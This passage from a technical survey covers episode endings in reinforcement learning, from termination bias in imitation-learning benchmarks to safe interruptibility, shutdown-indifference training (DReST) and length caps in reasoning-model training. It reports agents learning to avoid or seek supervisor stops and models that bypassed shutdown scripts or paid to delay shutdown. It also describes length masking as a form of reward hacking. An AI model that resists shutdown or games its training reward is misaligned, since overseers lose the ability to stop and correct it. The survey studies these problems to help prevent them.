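Recent work still uses both approaches. *RAPID* (2025), which teaches drones to fly fast around obstacles using a camera, builds on LS-IQ and handles absorbing states explicitly.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that instead relies on the sign of the reward. The paper studies robots that handle objects, in episodes that end when the robot succeeds, and notes that positive rewards would lead the robot to stay in the episode and never finish. The method bases its reward on how likely an imitation policy would be to take the same action. This likelihood has no upper limit for continuous actions, so the method adds a small constant to the policy's variance, which caps the reward. It then subtracts the cap from every reward, so that no reward is positive and the robot gains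 by finishing. This is sensible when success is the only ending, but if dropping the object also ended the episode, the same shift could teach the robot to drop it.

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) automated the search for reward formulas. They had a language model propose and modify formulas, and kept those that produced the best imitators. The resulting method outperformed the best human-designed ones and also worked in environments and with learning algorithms that were not used to develop it. Selecting formulas by their scores could still favour a biased one if the bias suits the tasks used in the search. Testing the chosen formula on tasks with good endings, bad endings and both kinds would show whether this had happened.

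A related error can arise without any reward formula. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the future states that followed each action. When a failure ends an episode, the data lacks the states that would have followed. Suppose nine in ten attempts at a shortcut end in a crash and the tenth reaches the goal. A method that uses only the relative frequency of observed future states can overestimate the shortcut, because the crashed attempts contribute so few of them. The paper corrects for the missing states in both value learning and policy improvement, and the agents then survived more often and reached more goals. The correction covers only failures, so an episode that reaches its time limit counts as survived even if the agent was about to crash.

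## Benchmarks that reveal the task through their endings

A learned ending, like the one Kostrikov and colleagues introduced, stops a reward formula from accidentally favouring long or short episodes, but the ending can still reveal the task to the agent. Researchers test imitation learning and reward learning (inferring a reward function from human data) by hiding a task's real reward and checking whether the agent can work out the goal from demonstrations or feedback. Many standard tests also have a hand-written rule that stops the episode when the agent succeeds or fails. An agent can score well by exploiting this rule, even if it has learned very little from the human data.

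### One bit is enough to balance a pole

The documentation for `imitation`, an open-source library of these algorithms, illustrates the problem with two classic control tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and every step earns 1 point. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12°, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches 500 steps. In MountainCar, the task Knox and Stone used, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill.

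Suppose a method learns only a constant reward c per step from its demonstrations. If c is positive, whatever its size, it acts as a survival bonus, so the best policy in CartPole is to keep the pole up, as it is under the real reward. If c is negative, the best policy is to drop the pole immediately. In MountainCar, any negative constant makes it best to reach the top as fast as possible.

The method therefore needs to learn only the sign of the reward, because the stopping rule determines the rest, including how far the pole may tilt and where the goal is. A method that chose the sign at random would be right half the time. Many reward formulas have a fixed sign, so a method using one doesn't have to learn even that. This is how Kostrikov and colleagues' untrained discriminator could reach a third of the expert's score on Hopper.

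*Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) tested this on harder tasks by training a GAIL discriminator without the expert's demonstrations. The resulting reward was always negative and contained no information about the expert. Agents still learned quickly in image-based grid worlds and 3D mazes where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. A version of GAIL that used the demonstrations failed on these tasks. The agents without demonstrations also failed in a grid where stepping into lava ended the episode, because the negative reward gave them no reason to prefer the goal to the lava.

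Dsouza ran each experiment only three times. Under this explanation, rewards that stayed constant throughout training should have worked as well as the discriminator's changing output, but they didn't. The changing output may have helped in some other way, perhaps by encouraging exploration. The effect was also weaker in a group of control tasks that included CartPole.

### Why correcting the bias leaves the leak

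Kostrikov and colleagues' correction leaves the information in episode endings intact. According to the documentation for the imitation library, it only gives every algorithm an equal chance to exploit that information. When a walking robot's episode ends at a fall, the discriminator learns to give the absorbing state a low reward. It can do this using only the input that marks that state, without detecting the fall from the robot's joint positions, because the stopping rule has already detected it.

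If the episode had a fixed length, a robot that fell would lie on the ground for the remaining steps. The discriminator would then have to learn from the demonstrations that lying there is unlike the expert's behaviour. This is closer to what a method has to do in the real world, where tasks rarely come with such an informative stopping rule.

For this reason, the library raises an error by default if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a method that learns from human comparisons on a task with variable-length episodes. It doesn't check episode length for behavioural cloning or DAgger, a related method in which an expert labels the states the agent visits. These two methods learn from individual steps, so they can't exploit the endings.

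Users can turn the check off with a setting called "allow_variable_horizon". The documentation says this may be appropriate for studying the bias itself, testing that the code runs, or training on a task where the stopping rule is trivial but the behaviour is complex. The developers don't plan to improve their algorithms' scores on variable-length tasks, because they don't consider such improvements real progress.

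### What comparisons between clips leave undetermined

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had already used fixed-length episodes for this reason. In their experiments, people watched pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A network learned to predict a reward for every step, so that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 was

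P = e^(R₁)/(e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips.

If each clip has k steps, adding a constant c to every step's reward multiplies both e^(R₁) and e^(R₂) by e^(kc). The factor cancels, so the comparisons can't determine c. In a variable-length task, however, the best policy may be to prolong the episode or to end it, depending on c. Christiano and colleagues note that their data doesn't determine the overall level of the reward, and they shift the predictions to average zero. With fixed-length episodes, this shift doesn't affect which policy is best.

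"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that it removed variable-length episodes because their endings revealed information about the task, which could have confounded a test of learning from human preferences alone. In the simulated robot tasks, episodes no longer ended when the robot fell. Instead, falling incurred a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended. The games still restarted, but the agent experienced them as one continuous episode.

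With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues still trained agents that nearly matched those trained on the real reward in eight robot tasks, although on some tasks human answers were only half as efficient as answers computed from that reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. They also taught Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. A stopping rule designed for upright hopping would probably have ended each attempt in mid-air.

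Freire and colleagues later tested an implementation of this method on tasks with variable-length episodes. Their DERAIL suite consists of small diagnostic tasks, each checking for one ability or common flaw. In the two early-termination tests described earlier, every step earns the same reward (+1 in one test, −1 in the other), so any two clips of equal length are tied. The network therefore learned nothing from the comparisons, and the agent kept its random initial reward. Some of the 15 training runs reached expert level by luck, while others did no better than random actions.

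The GAIL implementations in two popular libraries, imitation and Stable Baselines, failed the −1 test, and Justin Fu's implementation failed the +1 test. An algorithm can pass both tests just by learning the sign of the reward, so passing them is not evidence that it can learn a more complicated goal.

### Curiosity without a death signal

Information from endings can also confound experiments that use no human data. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score. The only reward was curiosity, measured as the error of a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, so agents were rewarded for reaching situations the network couldn't yet predict.

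This error is never negative, so it would act as a survival bonus if death were worth zero. Burda and colleagues note that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 at death is enough for a high score. A curious agent with a good score might therefore have learned only to stay alive. For this reason, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal and bootstrapped through every death into the next game, much as Knox and Stone made their maze task continuing.

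The agents still avoided dying, because a new game begins with scenes that the network has already learned to predict, which give little reward. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks. Dying therefore reduces the agent's reward even without an end-of-episode signal, but the agent has to learn this by playing.

Curious agents scored higher than random ones in 75% of the Atari games when the prediction network used learned image features, and in 70% when it used random features. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator. Random play is a weak baseline, though, and in some games the curious agents scored below it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to high scores because designers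 build games to reward exploration.

### Fixed-length versions of standard tasks

Several of the researchers behind DERAIL and imitation also developed seals, a toolkit with modified versions of standard tasks. It removes clues such as episode boundaries and scores in the observation, and ensures that the agent can observe everything the real reward depends on. In the seals versions of Ant, Hopper and Walker, the episode continues after a fall (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022, *imitation*). The standard versions of HalfCheetah and Swimmer never ended early. The toolkit also gives Atari games a constant length, but most of them still show the score on screen, according to the seals page *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*.

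Gleave and colleagues tested the library's algorithms on these five robot tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows their results rescaled so that random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

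GAIL comes close to the expert on all five tasks without help from endings, so it can learn a lot from demonstrations even though it can also score well without them. Behavioural cloning does nearly as well, which suggests these tests are fairly easy.

The AIRL results help separate termination bias from other problems. In Wang and Li's experiments, agents trained with the AIRL reward scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On the fixed-length tasks, AIRL matched the expert on Hopper, which is consistent with its earlier failure coming from a bias towards falling. But it still did poorly on Ant and Walker, and a bias towards ending early can't be the cause there because the episodes can't end early. The two teams used different code and settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

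A fixed episode length is harder to apply to tasks that normally end when the agent reaches the goal because, as Dsouza points out, it is unclear what the agent should do afterward. The demonstrations would have to show what the expert does for the rest of the episode, but existing recordings often stop at the goal.

### Reasons to keep a stopping rule

Stopping rules also make training faster, according to the imitation documentation. Without them, a robot that falls at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up spends 95% of the episode on the ground, where its actions hardly matter. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, resets an episode when the body drifts too far from the recording, so that the agent doesn't train on states it can't recover from. This rule gives the agent little information beyond what it is meant to have, because the rule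 is based on the movement the agent has to copy.

How much a stopping rule reveals also depends on the task. If an episode ends when a robot hand drops the Rubik's cube it has to solve, the agent can learn from the ending to hold on, but not which faces to turn. If a robot only has to stay upright, ending the episode when it falls reveals almost the whole task. According to the documentation, variable-length episodes are therefore acceptable for tasks like the cube, but researchers should disclose the stopping rule prominently because it still helps the agent.

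*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) keeps much of the speed advantage without having the environment reveal success. The researchers add a "Done" action to the end of every demonstration, and the agent ends its own training episodes by choosing that action, so it has to learn from the demonstrations when a task is finished. Training was significantly faster than when every episode ran to the time limit, because the agent could fit in more episodes.

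### Variable-length tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still use tests with variable-length episodes. Chirra and colleagues, who used a language model to search for reward formulas, fixed the episode length at 1,000 steps for the MuJoCo robots. They left it variable for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixing it made performance much worse. The agents may have lost useful practice or information they had been getting from the endings. The MinAtar scores would be a fair test of imitation only if the first explanation were correct.

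The AIRL reward did slightly better than GAIL's on the fixed-length robot tasks but poorly on MinAtar, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to its mostly negative values encouraging agents to end the episode. They also ran their search on a variable-length game, MinAtar's version of Space Invaders. The formula it found is

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes a given action in a given state than the agent does. This reward is always between 0 and 1, so it favours survival, which could have helped it win the search. But it also achieved a significantly higher average score than earlier formulas on the fixed-length robot tasks, where survival bias can't help. The formula's success is therefore not just a product of the endings.

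*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also limits its reward to between 0 and 1, and its algorithm records whether each step ended the episode. The paper tests the method on Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and HalfCheetah. In the standard versions of the first three, the episode ends when the robot falls, so this reward would encourage the robot to stay up regardless of what it had learned from the expert. The HalfCheetah result is better evidence of imitation because those episodes don't end early. With a single demonstration, the method scored 90.4 on HalfCheetah, compared with 88.4 for the expert.

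Hopper and Walker also remain standard tests in *SD2AIL* (2025), *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) and *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025). The meaning of a score on these tasks depends on whether the researchers let episodes continue after a fall. *SD2AIL* also tests on HalfCheetah, where its best return from one demonstration was 5,885, compared with 4,663 for the expert.

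A stopping rule can even reach the learner as text. In *PROF* (2025), a language model writes the reward function as code, and its instructions for Hopper state that the episode ends if the robot's height drops below 0.7. They also state that moving forward earns reward, which reveals much more of the task than the stopping rule does.

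## Agents stopped by a supervisor

A person can also end an episode. A safety driver takes the wheel, or an engineer presses an emergency stop, because the agent has done something unacceptable. The agent should learn from the stop that its behaviour was wrong. But a stop also cuts off all later reward, so the agent may learn to avoid being stopped for any reason. In some designs, it may learn to seek being stopped.

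### Learning from an emergency stop

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), by Ethan Pronovost, Khimya Khetarpal and Siddhartha Srinivasa, studies agents that never see the real reward. A supervisor watches and can only intervene by stopping the episode. The agent receives −1 for a step that triggers a stop and 0 for every other step.

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. An optimal policy played the supervisor, and stopped the episode whenever the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. The researchers compared two methods. RLIF, an existing method, only tries to avoid stops. Their own method, RIFT, also stays close to a prior policy, which had learned from demonstrations by behavioural cloning. At each step RIFT's objective is

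−(probability of a stop) − ω × (divergence from the prior policy)

where the divergence measures how differently the two policies choose actions, and ω was 0.001 for the lander. RLIF landed successfully in 62% of attempts and RIFT in 99%. When each stop came 32 steps late, which made it harder to tell what had caused it, RLIF's success rate fell to 1% and RIFT's stayed at 99%.

Avoiding stops is not enough to learn a task, because a stop rules out one behaviour without indicating a better one. This problem was clearest in separate runs where the supervisor followed a simple rule, stopping the lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed, much like the car that gets the most reward by staying parked. With the prior policy, the lander avoided the stops and also landed.

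### Avoiding stops that carry no penalty

In an appendix to the paper, Pronovost and colleagues isolated the effect of the ending by setting every reward to zero, including the penalty for a stop, so the agent had no reason to depart from its prior policy. But when the learner counted each stop as a termination, the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

Their explanation is that a stopped agent can't collect any later rewards, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective. They don't say which rewards were left to lose once they had set them all to zero. A likely candidate, though this is an inference, is a payment for randomness. Their algorithm, a version of SAC, belongs to a family that encourages exploration by adding a term to the reward at every step:

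α × H

Here H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how unpredictable its actions are, and α sets the size of the entropy reward. An agent that picks evenly among four actions has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. At α = 0.1 it receives an entropy reward of about 0.139 per step, or a discounted total of about 13.9 over an endless episode at γ = 0.99. If a stop counts as termination, the agent loses the remaining entropy rewards, so they act as a survival bonus.

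In the paper's theory, this shouldn't happen. The reward for randomness and the term for the prior policy have the same weight, and they cancel at every step for an agent that copies the prior exactly, so it loses nothing when it is stopped. In the experiments, however, the researchers fixed the weight on the prior policy while the software adjusted α automatically, so the two terms probably didn't cancel. The remainder could also have been negative, because the actions were continuous and the entropy of continuous actions can fall below zero. A negative remainder would have penalized each step and encouraged the agent to get itself stopped. The agent avoided stops, which suggests that the remainder was positive.

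The remedy is to count a stop as a truncation and bootstrap from the next state, as at a time limit. The target for a stopped step changes from −1 to

−1 + γV(s′)

In the example with 13.9 points still to come, the agent loses about 15 points if a stop is treated as termination, but only the 1-point penalty the designer chose if it is treated as truncation.

A truncated episode still deprives the agent of experience. When the researchers added mistaken stops, RIFT succeeded 91% of the time if the stops would interrupt about 90% of successful episodes, but 61% if they would interrupt 99%. Missed stops did less damage, and RIFT succeeded 95% of the time even when the supervisor failed to stop the agent at 99% of the steps where it should have. All of these supervisors were programs, and a person's stops might be less consistent.

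### Modelling the person who stops the agent

Sometimes a stop does end the task, as when a passenger who feels unsafe gets out of a self-driving car. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) treat the stop as a termination with a value of zero and have the agent learn what causes it.

In their model, the observer assigns a hidden cost to each action and keeps a running total C. The probability of a stop at each step is

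1/(1 + e^(b − C))

where b reflects the observer's patience. At b = 5, an agent that has done nothing wrong has a 0.7% chance of being stopped at each step. The chance is 12% once the costs reach 3, and 50% once they reach 5. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

The agent sees only whether the observer stopped it. A step without a stop suggests that the total cost was still low, and Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the cost of each action from steps with and without stops. Learning is slow when a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more cost then barely changes the probability of a stop. Their practical algorithm trains several networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid actions just because it is unsure about them. It adds the estimated total cost to the agent's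 observations because the agent needs to know how close it is to being stopped, just as an agent with a time limit needs to know how much time is left. It also discounts future rewards more heavily when a stop is likely.

This method did significantly better on a driving game and on MinAtar than penalising the agent for each stop. It had similar success with stops recorded from people in a driving task.

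Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so a stop can never benefit the agent. That suits a car whose passenger wants a comfortable ride, because the only way to avoid a stop is to drive better. If the agent could also block the passenger's access to the stop button, the same objective would reward it for doing so.

### Interruptions that don't affect learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, look for learning algorithms that give an agent no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. This roughly halves the expected reward for going out, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the designer considers the outside work more important.

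"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as part of the environment. During the interruption, the agent has to follow the operator's policy. An algorithm is safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on how the algorithm computes its targets. Q-learning and a similar algorithm, Sarsa, use

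- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes next)

If the operator forces a bad action, the Q-learning target doesn't change, because it uses the value of the best available action. The Sarsa target falls because it uses the value of the forced action, so the agent learns to avoid places where interruptions happen.

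In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's paper, an agent can stay in one state for 0.9 points a step or alternate between two states for 1 point a step. In the second state, an operator sometimes forces an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and alternating without interruptions is worth 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, alternating is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning learns to alternate. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

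Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the operator can't interrupt every time from the start. They also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily have this property. GRPO, the language-model algorithm described earlier, is a policy-search method. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the problem for several agents learning at the same time.

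Q-learning is also protected only if the episode continues after the interruption. If the program records the interruption as a termination, the target omits the value of the best next action. In the emergency-stop experiment, SAC learned to avoid stops when they counted as terminations, even though, like Q-learning, it can learn from actions that its current policy wouldn't take.

### Ideal agents and the sign of the reward

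*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that the basic incentive would remain even with a better learner, though some of these failures might disappear. The paper analyzes AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run, and a version of AIXI that already knows its environment.

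The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and observes nothing more, so a sum of 0.97 means a 0.03 probability of death. They prove that dying in this sense is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward, so the value of death stays at zero when the designer shifts the other rewards.

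Whether the agent avoids death depends on the sign of its rewards. If they lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment never chooses certain death when it could still earn something. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, putting them between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome. When all rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that is certain to kill it. The subtraction doesn't change the agent's information or its preferences among the outcomes it survives.

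An agent that has to learn about its environment also has trouble estimating the danger. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one that kills it with 10% probability at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous world at only about 11%, even if it is in that world. It can't observe its own death, so its experience never includes the strongest evidence of danger. Agents trained in episodes don't have this problem, because the learning algorithm keeps the data from episodes in which they died.

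Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. These rewards would favor death, so an agent that was at first unable to destroy itself would do so once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be a hard design problem. The agent would also have an incentive to seek other ways to die, including harmful ones.

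### Training for indifference to episode length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that neither resist shutdown nor seek it. These agents must satisfy a condition called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Such an agent can prefer one 100-step episode to another, but has no preference between a 100-step episode and a 50-step one. When free to choose the length, it picks one at random and then does as well as it can in that time. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes the agent unwilling to give anything up to change when shutdown happens.

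Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this called DReST and tested it in small grid worlds. The agent repeats the same task several times without being able to tell the repetitions apart. On repetition i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length)

where n is how often it has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by the best possible score removes the advantage of longer episodes, in which the agent can usually achieve more. The first factor penalises lengths the agent has chosen too often. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long one 8 times in 10. On the next repetition, perfect work earns 0.73 points in a long episode and 1.37 in a short one. Since the agent can't keep count, it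 does best by choosing each length half the time.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested DReST training on neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In their grid worlds, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents trained with an ordinary reward always made the same choice about the button in a given grid. Agents trained with DReST varied their choice, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means an even split between two episode lengths. In unfamiliar grids, the DReST agents also collected more of the coins available in the time they had chosen, 74% compared with 64% to 67% for the others. The researchers suspect that the randomness kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

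The language models read descriptions of office tasks and chose both a shutdown time and the quality of their work. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported near-perfect indifference in a fine-tuned model. In October, Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had partly caused their results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled the options. After DReST training, the four new models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for how randomly they chose the length, compared with less than 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. On average, the DReST-trained models still earned at least 99% of the best possible score for the length they chose.

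A harder test measured whether the models would give up points to delay shutdown, a choice they had not seen in training. In one case, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work worth 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work will then be worth only 1 point if shutdown is early or 7 if it is late. This trade raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the value of the work at either shutdown time, so an indifferent agent should refuse it. The table shows how often the models made such trades.

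| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST reduced how often every model paid to change its shutdown time, but all four still paid in about two-thirds of cases or more on the main test. The effect was larger when paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points, although the researchers added that test after noticing that the effect was strongest for small gains. More random answers can't fully explain the change, because randomness alone would move the rates towards 50%, and two models fell below that. The models still changed their shutdown time in at least 95% of cases where doing so improved their work at no cost.

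### Objections to indifference

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that indifferent agents give up too much performance. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short episode and 100 in a long one, an indifferent agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the longer episode becomes more valuable. The usefulness scores above don't measure this loss, because they compare the agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose.

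Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected score would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer episodes, and they want to prevent that preference. They propose that companies use DReST in training environments where outcomes are certain. In real use, where shutdown times are uncertain, they hope the agents will work normally but refuse to give anything up to change those times. Thornley has argued that such agents can be useful, but the team has not yet tested this. In the example above, an agent that refuses accepts an expected score of 5.1 when it could have had 5.5.

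Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. An earlier theorem by Thornley shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad points out that the theorem doesn't account for a person asking the agent to stop. Such a request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a further reason to comply. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which the AI models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 bypassed a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time to finish a set of maths problems. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

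This objection is weaker when indifference serves as a backup, because Cullen and colleagues intend it for agents that have learned the wrong goals, which may ignore a request. The backup is useful only if indifference is easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects it to be, because the rule is simple and a trainer can easily observe how long an episode lasts, but nobody has yet compared how easy the two are to instil.

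An indifferent agent might also create other agents that are not indifferent. In a reply, the researchers concede that POST alone doesn't rule this out. But they argue that exact copies would be indifferent too, and that the agent wouldn't go to extra effort to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

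## Length limits in training language models to reason

To train a language model to reason, developers give it a maths or programming problem, let it write out its working and an answer, and reward it if the answer is right. They also cap the length of the response, because long responses are slow and expensive to produce. A response that reaches the cap usually contains no answer, so developers have to decide how to score it.

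### A written response as an episode

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The reward is normally zero until the end, when a program checks the answer.

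The model can also choose an end-of-sequence token, which marks the response as complete. Stopping is therefore an action, and like any other action, training can make it more or less likely. A response that ends this way has terminated. If the response reaches the token limit first, the limit truncates it, perhaps only a few lines before the right answer.

Developers nearly always set the discount factor γ to 1, so the objective itself favours neither short nor long responses. Yang and colleagues note that few researchers have tried lowering γ to encourage short responses.

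Unfinished responses were a problem before reasoning models. In early training from human feedback, a learned reward model scored each response, but some developers gave a fixed low score to any response without an end token. This taught the model to finish, provided that finished responses usually scored higher than the fixed score. If they usually scored lower, the model would get more reward by never stopping.

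### A group of eight responses

GRPO, which can't bootstrap at a truncation, has the model write several responses to the same question, often 8 or 16, and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The figures below leave out the division by the standard deviation because it doesn't change the sign or order of the advantages within a group.

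Suppose two of eight responses are correct, four are wrong and two are cut off at the length limit. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the cut-off responses count as wrong, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong or cut-off response has an advantage of −0.25.

*DAPO* (2025), which presents a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this penalises sound reasoning merely for being long. One alternative, which DAPO calls overlong filtering, is to mask the cut-off responses, leaving them out of the training update. If they are also left out of the group average, the average over the other six is 1/3, so a wrong response has an advantage of about −0.33 and a cut-off one has 0.

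DAPO's final version uses a gradual penalty. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, it adds the following to the reward:

- 0, for responses of up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − length)/4,096, for longer responses within the limit
- −1, for responses over the limit

The basic reward in DAPO is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. After the length penalty, a correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and one that finishes on the last permitted token earns 0, still more than a short wrong answer. A cut-off response earns −2, so a model near the limit does better to guess than to keep working.

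Other developers give overlong responses a lower reward than wrong ones. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that is too long. The table compares these choices for the group of eight. The DAPO advantages are calculated for finished responses short enough to avoid the penalty, and are halved to put them on the same scale as the others.

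| Treatment of cut-off responses | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Masked but kept in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Gradual penalty (DAPO) | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| Scored below wrong | +1 | 0 | −1 |

With either kind of masking, a response that runs over the limit avoids the penalty that a wrong answer receives. Masking does not reward overrunning, because an advantage of zero does not push the model towards the tokens in that response. But the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when training makes wrong answers less likely, other responses must become more likely, and these can include responses that never finish.

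The treatments also differ in which groups of responses the model learns from. If none of the eight responses is correct, the first three treatments give every response an advantage of zero, while the last two still train the model to stay within the limit. If two responses are correct and the other six exceed the limit, leaving those six out of the average makes every advantage zero because the remaining two have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from its correct responses.

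### What masking optimises

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, explain the effect of masking by splitting accuracy into two factors. When a cut-off response counts as wrong, the accuracy on a question is

accuracy = (chance of finishing) × (accuracy of finished responses)

Training can raise overall accuracy by getting more responses to finish within the limit or by making the finished ones more accurate. Both happened when He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which at first cut off around 40% of its responses. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose because far fewer responses exceeded the limit, even though the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. After that, the accuracy of finished responses slowly improved.

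Masking is meant to direct training to the second factor, the accuracy of finished responses, so that the model improves its reasoning instead of just shortening it. But a model can also raise this accuracy by running over the limit on responses that would have been wrong. If three of the four wrong responses in the example ran over the limit, the accuracy of finished responses would double from 1/3 to 2/3, while overall accuracy stayed at 1/4.

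He and colleagues compared both kinds of masking with no masking. When they left cut-off responses out of the average, finished responses became more accurate, as intended, but the share of cut-off responses rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which the model raises the quantity it was trained on in a way the designers did not want. Masking that kept cut-off responses in the average gave results between those of the first kind of masking and no masking.

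He and colleagues then tested the models with a limit of 32K tokens, which cuts off few responses. All three reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, so masking had not improved reasoning. The unmasked model also used fewer tokens. In their main training run, which used no masking, the 8K stage cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at a similar accuracy. Responses became longer and more accurate once the limit rose. They therefore decided against masking.

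### When masking helps

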